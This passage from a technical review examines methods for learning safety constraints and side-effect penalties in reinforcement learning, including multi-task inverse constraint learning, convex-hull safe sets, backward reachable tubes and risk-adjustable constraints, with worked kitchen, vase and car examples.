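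Even so, a safety critic could be useful in a learned side-effect penalty because it can predict delayed harm, which the penalties learned from human feedback did not cover. Suppose people label broken vases, and a robot leaves a door open, letting in wind that breaks a vase four steps later. From those labels, the critic could learn to predict a high risk for walking away from the open door and a low risk for closing it.

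### Later tests on new tasks

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how many steps remain before an agent reaches an unsafe state, with a probability for each of several distances. They added this prediction to the agent's inputs instead of using it to block actions, because they had found that existing safe-exploration methods often made agents too cautious.

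In the first task, a simulated agent pressed buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards and moving objects. In the second, it travelled to a goal past hazardous areas. The researchers adjusted the inputs so the state had the same number of values in both tasks. They then froze the predictor, moved it to the second task, and trained a new policy there. The agent learned faster and came within its limit on safety violations sooner than an agent without the predictor.

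An agent that learned its predictor from scratch on the second task eventually did better than the one with the frozen predictor. Mani and colleagues attributed this to differences in where the unsafe states lay. For example, pressing a wrong button was a failure only in the first task, which is a milder version of the omelette problem. When they let the transferred predictor keep learning, its agent caught up in final performance and still met the cost limit sooner. These results give some support to the 2016 suggestion as a way to speed up learning, but less as a way to avoid learning about safety again.

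Two other methods build such differences into the critic's training. *MESA* (2021) trains a safety critic over several environments so that it can adapt quickly, then updates it with recorded data from the new environment. Li and colleagues let each task have its own unsafe states, and give the value function the agent's current belief about which task it faces. A broken egg could then count as a failure in one task and as progress in another. But the agent still receives a safety signal on the new task, which someone has to supply.

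*SAFE* (2025) tested a failure detector on tasks kept out of its training. The detector uses the internal features of a large robot model to predict whether the current attempt will fail, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. On the same kind of measure that Bolla used, expressed as a percentage, one version averaged 81.4 on familiar tasks and 78.0 on held-out ones, where the best of the older methods averaged 73.9. Signs of failure therefore seem to be partly shared across tasks, at least within one robot model. However, attempts were labeled by whether the robot completed its task, so an attempt in which it broke a vase but still delivered the box would count as a success.

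Another approach is to tell the critic in words what to avoid. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) gave a single critic instructions such as "avoid the milk box" while a robot arm moved a block. This lets the designer change the definition of failure without training a new critic. With familiar objects, the arm hit the named object in 26% of runs and touched an unnamed one in 74%. With objects that were not in the critic's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the instruction made much less difference.

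The critic's training labels came from exact distances in the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether general models that interpret images and text could supply the labels instead. They showed eleven models pictures of the scene and asked whether the robot had disturbed a specific object. Even with the object named in the question, the most accurate model overall recognised only 56% of the failures.

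## Learning shared constraints from demonstrations of many tasks

A safety critic learns from labelled failures. Demonstrations can replace some of those labels, because careful people do not break things to finish sooner. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, used such demonstrations to learn a *constraint*, a quantity that an agent must keep below a limit while it pursues its task. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. This is very close to the 2016 argument about painting and cleaning robots, which they did not cite.

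Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had already learned constraints shared across tasks in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Their method used safe demonstrations, each task's cost function and a model of the dynamics. Kim and colleagues wanted a method that would work with ordinary neural networks and reinforcement learning algorithms, and that wouldn't require the designer to know the mathematical form of the constraint.

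### What the expert did not do

The method needs an expert's demonstrations of a task and the task's reward function. If a policy could earn more than the expert by doing something the expert never did, the expert probably had a reason to avoid it. In the room with the vase, the expert carries the box around the vase and earns 4, although the straight route would earn 6. The reward function doesn't explain why the expert gave up 2 points, so something about the straight route is probably forbidden.

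Kim and colleagues called this *inverse constraint learning*. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Here the designer supplies the reward function, and the program looks for a constraint that explains why the expert didn't get more reward.

The inference can go wrong. An expert who doesn't know about a shortcut, or who avoids a window because of the draught, leaves the same evidence as one who is protecting a vase. The demonstrations also give no evidence about actions that earn less reward than what the expert did, since the expert would not choose those anyway.

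Many constraints fit the same demonstrations of a single task, as *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) points out, and the most extreme one forbids everything the expert did not do. Training tends to drift towards that extreme. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually encourage varied actions, so the learner occasionally visits every state it can reach. If the program picks the constraint that best separates the learner from the expert, penalising each of those states that the expert did not visit improves the separation. The resulting constraint is harmless on the original task, but it may prevent a robot from completing a new one.

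Demonstrations of more tasks reduce the problem, because each expert shows that additional behaviour is acceptable. Someone making a sandwich has no reason to open the dishwasher, but someone clearing the table does, so a constraint shared by both tasks has to permit opening it.

### A game between policies and a constraint

Kim and colleagues assumed that the tasks have the same dynamics and constraint and differ only in reward. They set up a two-player game in which one player trains a policy for each task to earn as much reward as possible without violating the current constraint. The other player looks for a constraint that penalises those policies but not the experts.

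The constraint c gives a cost to each action in each state. Writing J(π, f) for the expected total of f over an episode under policy π, the game for K tasks is

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K \ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\, r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\, r^k-\lambda^k c)\Big]$$

Here r^k is the reward for task k, π_E^k is the expert's policy and π^k is the learner's. The bracketed term is the expert's reward minus the learner's, after subtracting each one's penalty for constraint violations. Training adjusts the learner's policies to reduce this difference and the constraint to increase it.

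Each task has its own penalty strength, λ^k. The program sets it automatically by training a policy, checking whether the policy exceeds the cost limit, and raising λ^k if it does. In the room with the vase, the strength would rise past 2 for the box and past 4 for the lamp, so the robot would avoid the vase in both tasks. A fixed strength of 3 had protected the vase only in the box task. Because λ^k starts at zero and rises only after the robot has exceeded the cost limit, the search needs a simulator or some other place where breaking a vase does little harm.

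The full loop is as follows:

1. Discard every candidate constraint that any of the experts would violate, and pick one of those that remain.
2. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as it can under this constraint.
3. Choose a new constraint that gives the learners' policies the highest cost relative to the experts, averaged over all tasks and all rounds so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then keep the constraint that does best on validation data, which the program has not used for fitting.

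Averaging over earlier rounds keeps the program from losing constraints it has already learned. Once the policies have learned to avoid damaging the plates, their latest behaviour contains no evidence that plates matter, so a constraint fitted only to that behaviour could no longer protect them.

### Two tasks in one kitchen

Suppose a robot has two tasks, delivering a sandwich and delivering dirty dishes. It can cross the kitchen past a stack of plates, by the window, or by the oven. Going past the plates knocks some of them over. Each delivery adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The route past the plates takes 4 steps in both tasks. The window route takes 6 steps for the sandwich and 8 for the dishes, while the oven route takes 8 for the sandwich and 6 for the dishes. The experts avoid the plates and otherwise choose the shortest route, so the sandwich expert goes by the window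 and the dishes expert goes by the oven.

The first round has no constraint. Suppose each learner goes past the plates 80% of the time and takes each of the other routes 10% of the time. The last two columns show how much more often the learner takes each route than the expert does.

| Route | Reward, sandwich | Reward, dishes | Learner minus expert, sandwich only | Learner minus expert, both tasks |
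|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the plates | 6 | 6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| By the window | 4 | 2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| By the oven | 2 | 4 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

If each route's penalty must be either 0 or 1, the best way to separate learner from expert is to set it to 1 wherever the difference is positive. Given only the sandwich task, the program forbids the plates and the oven. A robot that later carries the dishes under this constraint has to go by the window, and earns 2 instead of 4. Given both tasks, the program forbids only the plates. In the second round, both learners take the same routes as the experts, so no difference remains to penalize.

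Demonstrations of two tasks won't show everything that is allowed. If neither expert ever needs the pantry, but the learners sometimes wander in, the program will forbid the pantry too. A third expert, fetching flour, is needed to show that the pantry is allowed.

The same rule handles the omelette problem badly. If a third expert has to break eggs, step 1 discards every constraint that gives that expert's work a positive total cost. If costs can't be negative, this includes any constraint against breaking eggs, so nothing stops the robot that stocks the refrigerator from breaking them either.

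### When a constraint should work on new tasks

Kim and colleagues gave two conditions under which a learned constraint should protect people on tasks outside the training data. One is geometric. If a policy is written as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, and a constraint as a matching list of costs, then the policies whose total cost equals the limit lie on a flat surface, and finding the constraint means finding that surface.

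Identifying the constraint takes as many experts as there are state-action pairs, because each pair is a dimension of the problem, just as fixing a plane in three dimensions takes three points. Each expert must earn the most reward the constraint allows, and must be able to earn more by violating it. No expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. If all this holds, the demonstrations determine the constraint completely, except for its scale.

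A room with 25 squares, four moves and a vase that is either intact or broken has 200 state-action pairs, and would need 200 experts. A robot that moves continuously has infinitely many pairs. Kim and colleagues considered this condition too strong for realistic problems. They also thought it unnecessary, because a robot only needs correct penalties in places where it has a reason to go for its tasks.

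The other condition is statistical. It assumes that the old and new tasks are independent random draws from the same distribution, and asks how many tasks are enough to judge each candidate constraint by its average result:

$$K \;\gtrsim\; \frac{4T^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

Here K is the number of tasks, N the number of candidate constraints, T the length of an episode, ε the largest acceptable error and δ the chance of exceeding it. The error concerns the average difference in total cost between the learner and the expert.

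With 1,000 candidates, ten-step episodes, an error of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives roughly 4,000 tasks, which is 400 times the logarithm of 20,000 (about 9.9). An error of 1 is moderate if the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, since an episode can then cost at most 10. The formula is only a rough scale, and the exact constants from the proof give about 2,100 tasks. Increasing the candidates to a million would less than double the number of tasks, while halving the error would quadruple it.

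The multi-task experiment used ten tasks. The theory gives a number of tasks that is always enough, but fewer may be enough in an easy case, so using ten doesn't contradict it. However, the theory gives no guarantee for a constraint learned from ten tasks.

The final guarantee is that, on an average new task, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most 3εT plus a term that shrinks with more rounds of training. With the numbers above, 3εT is 30, which is more than an episode can cost, so the guarantee is uninformative in this case. The proof seems to multiply an error that already covers the whole episode by T, so a more careful version could probably give a tighter bound.

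Computing time is another limit, because every round trains a policy for every task. With 2,100 tasks, ten rounds would take 21,000 training runs. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, ran the method on about 200 tasks, in which a simulated car drove between different points without hitting a round obstacle. They stopped there because of the computing time training required, and attributed the remaining errors to places the experts had not covered.

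### Learning a speed limit and a boundary

Kim and colleagues began with experiments on one task at a time, using the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving in one direction. In one experiment it had to keep its speed at or below 0.75, and in another it had to stay on one side of a slanting line. The researchers trained expert policies with the true constraint and collected 20 demonstrations from each.

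The table compares the learner with the expert, averaged over three training runs. "Chou's method" is Kim and colleagues' own version. They replaced the original method's way of sampling alternative routes because they considered it impractical for episodes of more than 1,000 steps.

| Constraint | Method | Error in the constraint | Reward compared with expert | Total cost compared with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
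| Position | Kim, round 1 | 0.052 | 569 lower | 270 lower |
| Position | Kim, round 10 | 0.000 | 72 higher | 134 lower |
| Position | Chou's method | 0.311 | 385 lower | 1,958 higher |
| Speed | Kim, round 1 | 0.249 | 12 lower | 244 higher |
| Speed | Kim, round 10 | 0.006 | 47 higher | 22 higher |
| Speed | Chou's method | 0.246 | 28 higher | 135 higher |

After ten rounds, the program had found both constraints almost exactly. The ant with the speed limit still broke the limit slightly more than its expert did. When the researchers added random noise to the experts' movements, the program no longer recovered the exact constraints, but the learners got more reward than the noisy experts and were about as safe.

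One task was enough here because the researchers had limited which constraints could be learned. The constraint had to be a linear function of the ant's speed alone in one experiment and of its position alone in the other. A linear boundary can't forbid every place the expert happened not to visit. In a kitchen, the equivalent would be telling the program that the constraint concerns plates and letting it learn how many the robot may break.

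### Ten routes through a maze

In the multi-task experiment, the ant had to cross a maze from the left side to one of ten goals in the rightmost column. Each goal was a separate task with two possible starting points. Each step inside a wall had a true cost of 1, which was hidden from the learner. The learner had only the rewards, the expert demonstrations for all ten tasks, and a simulator that let the ant walk through walls.

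To simplify the walking, the researchers had a planner choose a path on a ten-by-ten grid and used controllers trained in advance to move the ant north, south, east or west. The experiment therefore tested only whether the program could learn where the walls were, since the ant did not have to learn to walk around them.

The program approximately recovered the real maze when it learned from all ten tasks together, but when it learned from a single task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten. The learners matched the experts' reward and violations after one round, and the map of the walls improved in later rounds.

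Kim and colleagues also tried learning ten separate constraints and combining them, by taking either the average or the highest cost for each cell. Neither worked, probably because both methods block cells that are on only one expert's route. If each constraint permits only the cells on its own expert's route, the other nine constraints forbid such a cell. Its average cost is then 0.9 and its highest cost is 1, both above the 0.5 that the researchers counted as a wall.

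They did not report taking the lowest cost, which would forbid a cell only if all ten constraints did. This rule gives the right answer in the kitchen. A constraint learned from the sandwich task alone forbids the plates and the oven, and one learned from the dishes alone forbids the plates and the window, so the rule forbids only the plates. In the maze, it would in effect forbid the cells that no expert entered. If ten experts cover most of the corridors, that might be nearly as good as the learned constraint, with no game and no policies to train. The experiment shows that pooling the demonstrations helps, but not how much the game adds.

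The maze experiment also doesn't show transfer to a new task. The learner had demonstrations for every goal it was tested on. The appendices describe the same ten goals and don't report a test on a goal kept out of training. Kim and colleagues presented the maze as support for their argument that data from many tasks helps constraints generalise to future ones. An accurate map of the walls would probably help with an eleventh goal, but nobody measured this. Training on nine goals and testing on the tenth would have been a small addition.

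Other researchers have since adapted the method to learn safety functions for controllers (*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, 2025). In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) tried it in unseen environments with rules about the order of events. The method cannot represent such rules, and the resulting agents broke them in more than 85% of episodes.

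### Demonstrations with unknown rewards

A program can detect that an expert gave up reward only if it has the expert's reward function. Researchers have this function when the expert is a policy they trained themselves. It is harder to get for people, because two drivers on the same road may have different destinations and preferred speeds. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that does not need it.

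The method assumes that every demonstration is safe and that each constraint limits a weighted sum of known features. If two policies respect such a limit, any mixture of them does too. The method therefore treats a policy as safe if its feature totals match those of some mixture of the demonstrations, and as unsafe otherwise. The safe feature totals form the *convex hull* of the demonstrations' totals, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

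Suppose the features are minutes spent near the stove and minutes spent near the plates. One cook spends 2 minutes near the stove and 6 near the plates, and another spends 6 and 2. A robot that spends 4 minutes near each is halfway between them, so it is safe under any limit of this kind that both cooks respect. The method forbids a robot from spending only 1 minute near each, even though that seems safer, because it isn't a mixture of the two cooks' times.

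Kim and colleagues objected to this kind of caution. They argued that a learner that can only replay what experts have done cannot meaningfully generalise and may do extremely badly on a new task. Their method also uses a list of plausible constraints. For example, if the designer knows that time near the plates can only do harm, the robot that spends 1 minute there is acceptable.

Lindner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the hull, there are constraints under which all the demonstrations are optimal but that policy is unsafe. In the example, the kitchen might have a rule that someone must watch the stove for at least 2 minutes. Both cooks obey it, but the robot that spends 1 minute there does not. Which method is better depends on whether the designer can rule out such constraints in advance.

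They also proved that the reward lost to this caution disappears as demonstrations accumulate, provided the demonstrations are close to optimal and come from the same range of rewards as the new tasks. As with the other method, the guarantee requires a lot of data. If the true safe set has 100 corners, the formula for perfect demonstrations gives about 15,200 as the number needed to keep the chance of losing any reward below 5%. In a driving simulator, around 200 were enough for good results.

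The experiments give mixed evidence on whether Lindner's method does more than replay demonstrations. In a ten-by-ten gridworld, a simple program that picked the best existing demonstration did exactly as well as the method, even when the goals were new, so there the method was only replaying what experts had done. At a simulated road junction, however, constraints learned from left and right turns also allowed a car to drive straight on safely, and picking an existing demonstration did much worse. A policy has to match a mixture of demonstrations only in its feature totals, so with broad features it can take a route that nobody demonstrated. Sometimes the method found no acceptable policy, and the car stood still before the junction.

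### Why a single penalty may not be enough

Lindner and colleagues also proved that experts may share a constraint even when no single penalty, added to each of their rewards, would explain what they do. This result directly concerns the 2016 suggestion.

The proof uses an example with two actions, such as a robot going through a left or a right door. The robot may use each door at most half the time, so it has to use them equally. In the first task, both doors give a reward of 1, so the robot is willing to use both only if they carry the same penalty. In the second task, the left door gives 0 and the right door gives 1, so the right door's penalty must be exactly 1 higher, and no fixed penalty can meet both conditions.

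Kim and colleagues replied that the result doesn't apply to their method, because the method scales the constraint differently for each task. This scaling solves the example. If the constraint gives a penalty of 1 for using the right door, a strength of 0 works for the first task and a strength of 1 for the second. Scaling would not solve a third task in which only the left door is rewarded, because the robot would need a penalty on the left door, and the strength can't be negative. The robot is under two constraints, one for each door, and the method learns only one.

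Lindner and colleagues found a similar problem in a driving simulator. They used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a penalty shared by all the demonstrations, then added it to a new reward. The car mostly avoided crashes, which also lowered its reward, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances that conflicted with the reward. It violated constraints much more often on the new task than on the old ones. They thought the penalty was probably no longer the right size, as with the box and the lamp.

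*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) combines parts of both approaches. Its program sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with similar preferences and learns a reward for each group. It then forbids a state only if doing so makes the demonstrations of every group more likely. The program therefore does not need the experts' rewards as input, and it still produces a list of forbidden states that a designer can inspect. The published test is in a gridworld.

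## Moving learned constraints to new tasks, robots and dynamics

Kim and colleagues inferred one constraint from demonstrations of ten tasks, but tested it only on those ten. Other researchers have reused a learned constraint or reward to train agents on a new task, with a different robot or in altered surroundings. Reuse was least reliable when the task changed and all the demonstrations came from a single task.

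### Two robots and two tasks

Baert, Leroux and Simoens transferred constraints between robots and between tasks in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. They used two simulated robots, a simple one called Point and a two-wheeled one called Car, which is harder to steer. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a marked place without entering hazardous areas on the floor. In the Push task, it had to push a box to the marked place.

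Their program learns from an expert's recorded movements. It describes each step by the robot's velocity and acceleration and by readings from 16 sensors that measure how close the hazards are. A decision tree divides these measurements wherever the expert's values form separate clusters, producing a set of boxes that contain the demonstrations. Any step outside the boxes counts as a violation. Unlike Kim and colleagues' method, this one needs neither the expert's reward function nor a simulator to learn the constraint, and the designer can read the result as a list of rules.

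The researchers trained each robot on each task four times, once with the rules from each combination of robot and task. The table gives the average reward, with the true cost of entering hazards in brackets.

| Rules learned from | Point, Goal | Car, Goal | Point, Push | Car, Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 (27.9) | 4.9 (35.1) | 0.6 (54.5) | 0.7 (47.4) |
| Car, Goal | 12.2 (41.0) | 15.1 (33.7) | 0.9 (50.3) | 0.7 (48.7) |
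| Point, Push | 0.5 (4.5) | 0.1 (6.5) | 0.6 (26.2) | 0.4 (18.7) |
| Car, Push | 0.1 (13.9) | 0.3 (14.4) | 0.5 (25.7) | 0.5 (24.6) |

Moving rules between robots on the same task worked best, though not equally well in both directions. Point kept 88% of its reward with Car's rules for the Goal task, but its cost rose by 47%. Car earned only a third of its usual reward with Point's rules, though its cost hardly changed.

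Changing the task did more harm. Rules learned on the Goal task were too lenient for the Push task and roughly doubled the cost, while those learned on Push were so strict that robots on the Goal task earned almost no reward.

The Push results are hard to interpret because no robot learned to push well. The training algorithm performed poorly even with the true constraints, so the "expert" demonstrations came from a robot that mostly failed. The strict rules may reflect those poor demonstrations more than the pushing task. The tables also omit results for a robot trained without any constraint, so it is unclear whether a cost of 54.5 is any lower than that robot would have incurred.

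Another possible reason for the losses is that some rules describe how one robot happened to drive on one task. The list for Point on the Goal task starts with such rules, which limit acceleration and speed and include a ban on driving forwards faster than 1.46. It continues with safe distances from hazards, which describe the hazards themselves. Baert and colleagues found a similar pattern in rules they learned from recordings of German highway traffic. One rule made the car move left when the left lane had long gaps, which they admitted was debatable.

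They also shortened the lists by deleting any rule that the robot almost never broke during training, reasoning that it was probably not a real constraint. Deleting these rules is reasonable for the old task, but risky if the designer wants to reuse the list. A robot that only works on the west side of a room never has a reason to hit a vase on the east side, so the program would delete the rule that protects the vase, even though the next task might be on the east side.

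### A learned reward shared by many tasks

*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) uses almost exactly the separation that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016. Each reward has a task part and a shared part, like Lindner and colleagues' R_task and R_env. The designer writes the task part, and the program learns the shared part from experts. A household robot's task might be to take out the garbage, which is fairly easy to check with a camera. The shared part would cover handling delicate objects with care, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. Glazer and colleagues preferred a reward to a constraint because a reward can slightly penalize energy use without forbidding it.

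Each task has its own policy, but all the tasks share one learned reward, f. A *discriminator* tries to tell the experts' steps from the learners', using the score

$$D_t = \frac{\exp(f + R_{\text{task},t})}{\exp(f + R_{\text{task},t}) + \pi_t(a \mid s)}$$

where R_task,t is the designer's reward for task t and π_t is the learner's policy on that task. Training adjusts f to raise this score on the experts' steps and lower it on the learners'. Because the task reward is already in the formula, f only has to account for what the task reward doesn't explain. At the start of training f is random, so the researchers gave it little weight until a policy began to do well on its task.

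They then asked whether a new agent trained from scratch with the finished f would behave like the experts. They used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. The two shared behaviours they invented were moving the gripper at a speed of 0.8 and keeping the total size of the commands to the arm at 3.

Learning from a single task failed. The arm that trained alongside f moved at the right speed, but a new arm trained with the finished f did not, even on the same task with the same target. The correlation between the learned and true rewards for speed was only 0.18. A likely reason is that the discriminator compares the experts only with the current learner, so f can lose what it learned once the learner moves at the right speed. Kim and colleagues had kept the policies from earlier rounds to avoid this.

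More varied demonstrations gave better results. The table shows how close new arms came to the target values.

| Shared reward learned from | Tested on | Speed | Command size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five targets of one task | New targets, same task | 82–93% | 90–92% |
| Five targets of one task | A different task | 20–50% | 43–63% |
| Six tasks, five targets each | A held-out task | 86% | 92% |
| No shared reward | The held-out task | 40% | 52% |

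A reward learned from one task apparently did not help on another. Across all pairs of different tasks, new arms averaged 33% of the target speed and 56% of the target command size, about the same as an arm without any shared reward on the held-out task. With six training tasks, the shared reward closed about three quarters of the speed gap between the arm without it and an expert, and the correlation rose to 0.88. The arms still succeeded at the held-out task at least 98.9% of the time.

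This is good evidence for training over many tasks, as the 2016 paper proposed. But the program also learned from 30 combinations of task and target instead of five, which could explain some of the improvement. Training on 30 targets of a single task would show how much of it came from variety in the tasks.

Glazer and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours that should be easy to transfer. All the tasks used the same arm, with the same observations and commands, and command size doesn't depend on the surroundings. The shared behaviours also didn't interfere with the tasks, since arms succeeded with or without them. Protecting a vase is harder, because a task without a vase provides no information about vases, and avoiding one may reduce task reward. The new arms also added f to the task reward at a fixed strength, so a task with larger-scale rewards could overwhelm it, as the lamp task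 did.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* also separates the constraints experts share from their individual preferences, but doesn't test reuse. Shah and colleagues gave their program 20 unlabelled routes across a small grid, half from an expert who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks. Neither expert entered the water. On a five-by-five grid, the program's map of forbidden squares had a mean squared error of 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. Separating the experts made little difference to the error, which was 0.0267 when the program treated them as one group and 0.0233 when it used two. The variation between runs was much larger than that difference. The program also forbade some harmless squares that neither expert had visited.

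### A car that can no longer stop

Qadri and colleagues found a reason constraints inferred from demonstrations may not suit another machine, even if the program infers them correctly. They distinguished the *failure set*, the states in which failure has already occurred, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also includes every state from which failure can no longer be avoided.

A car driving towards a wall shows the difference. The failure set consists of the states in which the car has hit the wall. But a car at speed v that can slow down by at most b metres per second every second needs a distance of

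$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second with b = 8, this is 25 metres. If the car is only 15 metres from the wall, nothing has broken yet, but a crash is certain. That state is in the tube. A loaded truck with b = 4 needs 50 metres to stop from the same speed, so its tube is larger, although the wall is the same.

A careful driver never enters the tube, because that would lead to a crash. Demonstrations therefore look the same whether the driver's rule is "don't hit the wall" or "don't get too close to the wall to stop". Qadri and colleagues proved that the two rules allow exactly the same best policies, so no program can determine which rule a driver is following from examples of safe driving alone.

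They also showed which rule the program picks. In a simplified version of Kim and colleagues' method, the ideal constraint gives each state a cost of

$$c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. An unconstrained learner that varies its actions will sometimes visit every state. The expert never visits the tube, so the denominator is zero there and the cost is infinite. Everywhere else the cost is finite, provided the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally. Real experts don't, so in practice the learned constraint probably also covers some safe places.

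To test this, Qadri and colleagues gave a simulated car two sets of controls, one agile and one that could change the car's speed and direction less than half as much. A disturbance could also push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could reverse at 0.9, fast enough to back away from the obstacle against the push, but the other could reverse at only 0.1. The researchers computed each car's tube with a standard solver and inferred a constraint from each car's demonstrations. Each learned constraint resembled the computed tube for that car. The agile car's tube was nearly the same as the obstacle, and the less agile car's tube was larger. The researchers suggested that earlier work, which often used agile robots, had given the false impression that such methods recover the obstacle itself.

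The effect of reusing a constraint depends on which machine it was learned on. If a designer moves the truck's constraint to the car, the car has to stay 50 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, although 25 metres would be enough. The car is safe but overcautious, and may be unable to do some tasks.

Moving the car's constraint to the truck causes a different problem, because the constraint allows driving at 20 metres per second when the wall is 40 metres away, where the truck is already certain to crash. A policy trained on whole journeys can learn to brake earlier. But a system that uses the constraint only to check the truck's next position, as a safety filter might, will detect the danger too late to prevent the crash.

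Qadri and colleagues argued that moving a constraint from a moderately agile machine to a less agile one also makes the new machine overcautious. That doesn't follow if the old machine's tube lies inside the new machine's, as they assume. A truck that still has room to stop before the wall can do so without entering the car's smaller tube, so the car's constraint rules out none of the truck's safe options. All of these conclusions are theoretical, since the researchers didn't train a policy with another machine's constraint.

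They proposed collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the car and the truck, this would leave the car's limit of 25 metres, and adding a vehicle with better brakes would move the boundary closer to the wall. They also suggested describing states by features that don't depend on the machine. "The vase is broken" is one such feature. "The robot is within half a metre of the vase" is not, because it could be harmless for a slow robot and disastrous for a fast one. A factory robot would need machine-independent features to reuse what a cleaning robot had learned.

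### Adjusting the caution

If a learned constraint is too lenient or too strict for a new task, the designer could adjust it instead of learning another one. Yoo and Seo (2025), in *DIAL*, built a method around this idea. For each route, their model gives a range of estimates of how likely the route is to be safe, instead of a single number. The designer then chooses a *risk level*, λ, and the agent uses the average of only the lowest estimates:

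$$\text{CVaR}_\lambda = \mathbb{E}\big[\zeta \mid \zeta \le \text{VaR}_\lambda\big]$$

Here ζ is the estimated chance that the route is safe, and VaR_λ is the value below which a fraction λ of the estimates fall. Suppose the model gives five equally likely estimates: 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. At λ = 1, the agent uses their average, 0.83. At λ = 0.4, it uses the average of the lowest two, 0.65, which makes it more cautious.

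During training, the program draws λ at random, so the model learns to work at every level. It also trains a policy to visit as wide a range of states as it safely can. The new agent starts from this policy, and the constraint model receives no further training.

At a simulated road junction, Yoo and Seo's method learned from left and right turns, and the car then had to reach a new destination in heavier traffic. With more demonstrations, the car earned more reward and broke fewer constraints. Lindner and colleagues' method, which uses mixtures of demonstrations, did slightly better with few demonstrations but improved little with more. Yoo and Seo's car failed to reach its destination about 20% of the time, because of traffic jams or collisions among the other cars.

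The researchers had already defined the four kinds of event that mattered at this junction: speeding, following too closely, collisions and leaving the road. The program had to learn only four thresholds, one for how often each kind of event was acceptable.

They also tested their method on four simpler control tasks and compared it with two other methods. One added an average of learned rewards to the new task's reward, and the other used an average of separately learned constraints.

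| Task | Cost limit | Added reward | Averaged constraints | Yoo and Seo's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | 0.5 | 4.26 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 5 | 99.4 | 86.1 | 3.66 |
| Go around a hazard | 10 | 98.7 | 74.7 | 4.32 |
| Reach random goals among hazards | 25 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 20.3 |

Only Yoo and Seo's method stayed within the limit every time. It earned about as much task reward as the best alternative on the pole and hazard tasks, more on the hill task, and about a fifth less on the task with random goals. The added reward, which is closest to the 2016 proposal, did worst on cost, although averaging learned rewards is a crude way to find what they share.

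The demonstrations for these four tasks came from an agent that had no task and only explored safely, so the experiment didn't move a constraint from one task to another. Exploring is still a sensible way to cover places that no particular task requires. The exploring agent had also trained on the true costs, which someone had to write. The new agents inherited both the exploring policy and the constraint, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

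Choosing λ is difficult in a new setting. Yoo and Seo tried several values and settled on 0.5 for the first three control tasks and 0.1 for the last. They warned that a poor choice could make the agent too cautious or too reckless. A designer who cannot measure damage on the new task can judge λ only by the task reward, and a reckless agent may well earn more of it.

### Rules about the order of events

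Some constraints concern what has to happen first, as when a robot might be allowed to leave a room only after shutting the door. Cho and colleagues expressed such constraints in temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always" and "until". Their program recombines and alters candidate formulas until it finds one that every demonstration satisfies but the learners' attempts often break. In one navigation task, the hidden rule was to always avoid red regions and to avoid blue regions until reaching a green one.

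They then used the learned formulas to train new policies with the same goals in changed surroundings. The navigation areas were 1.5 times larger, with the coloured regions rearranged. A robot that had learned to wipe flat ground had to wipe wavy surfaces. A gripper that had practised putting a peg into holes tilted by up to 10 degrees faced tilts of 45 and 90 degrees.

With the peg, the new policies broke the true rule in 63.3% of episodes, although one violation at any moment was enough to count and most violations were slight. Much of the trouble seems to have come from the training algorithm, which let policies violate the learned formula to earn more reward. The formula itself was probably not the main cause. When Cho and colleagues looked only at episodes that obeyed it, using one example formula for each task, the true rule was broken in 11.2% of episodes for the peg, none for wiping,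 and 1.3% and 18.5% for two navigation rules. A learned constraint can therefore transfer to new surroundings and still provide very little protection if the new agent doesn't reliably obey it.

The researchers also used a learned formula on a real robot arm, which put pegs into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees. The arm trained for four hours in each setting. In a task where mistakes break things, some of the damage could happen during training, before the arm has learned to obey the constraint.

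## Teaching language-model agents which tool calls change the world

The agents described so far pushed boxes, crossed grids or moved robot arms. A language-model agent acts by calling software tools. It writes the name of a tool and its inputs, a program runs the tool, and the agent receives the result as text. Its side effects include sending emails that nobody asked for and deleting calendar events.

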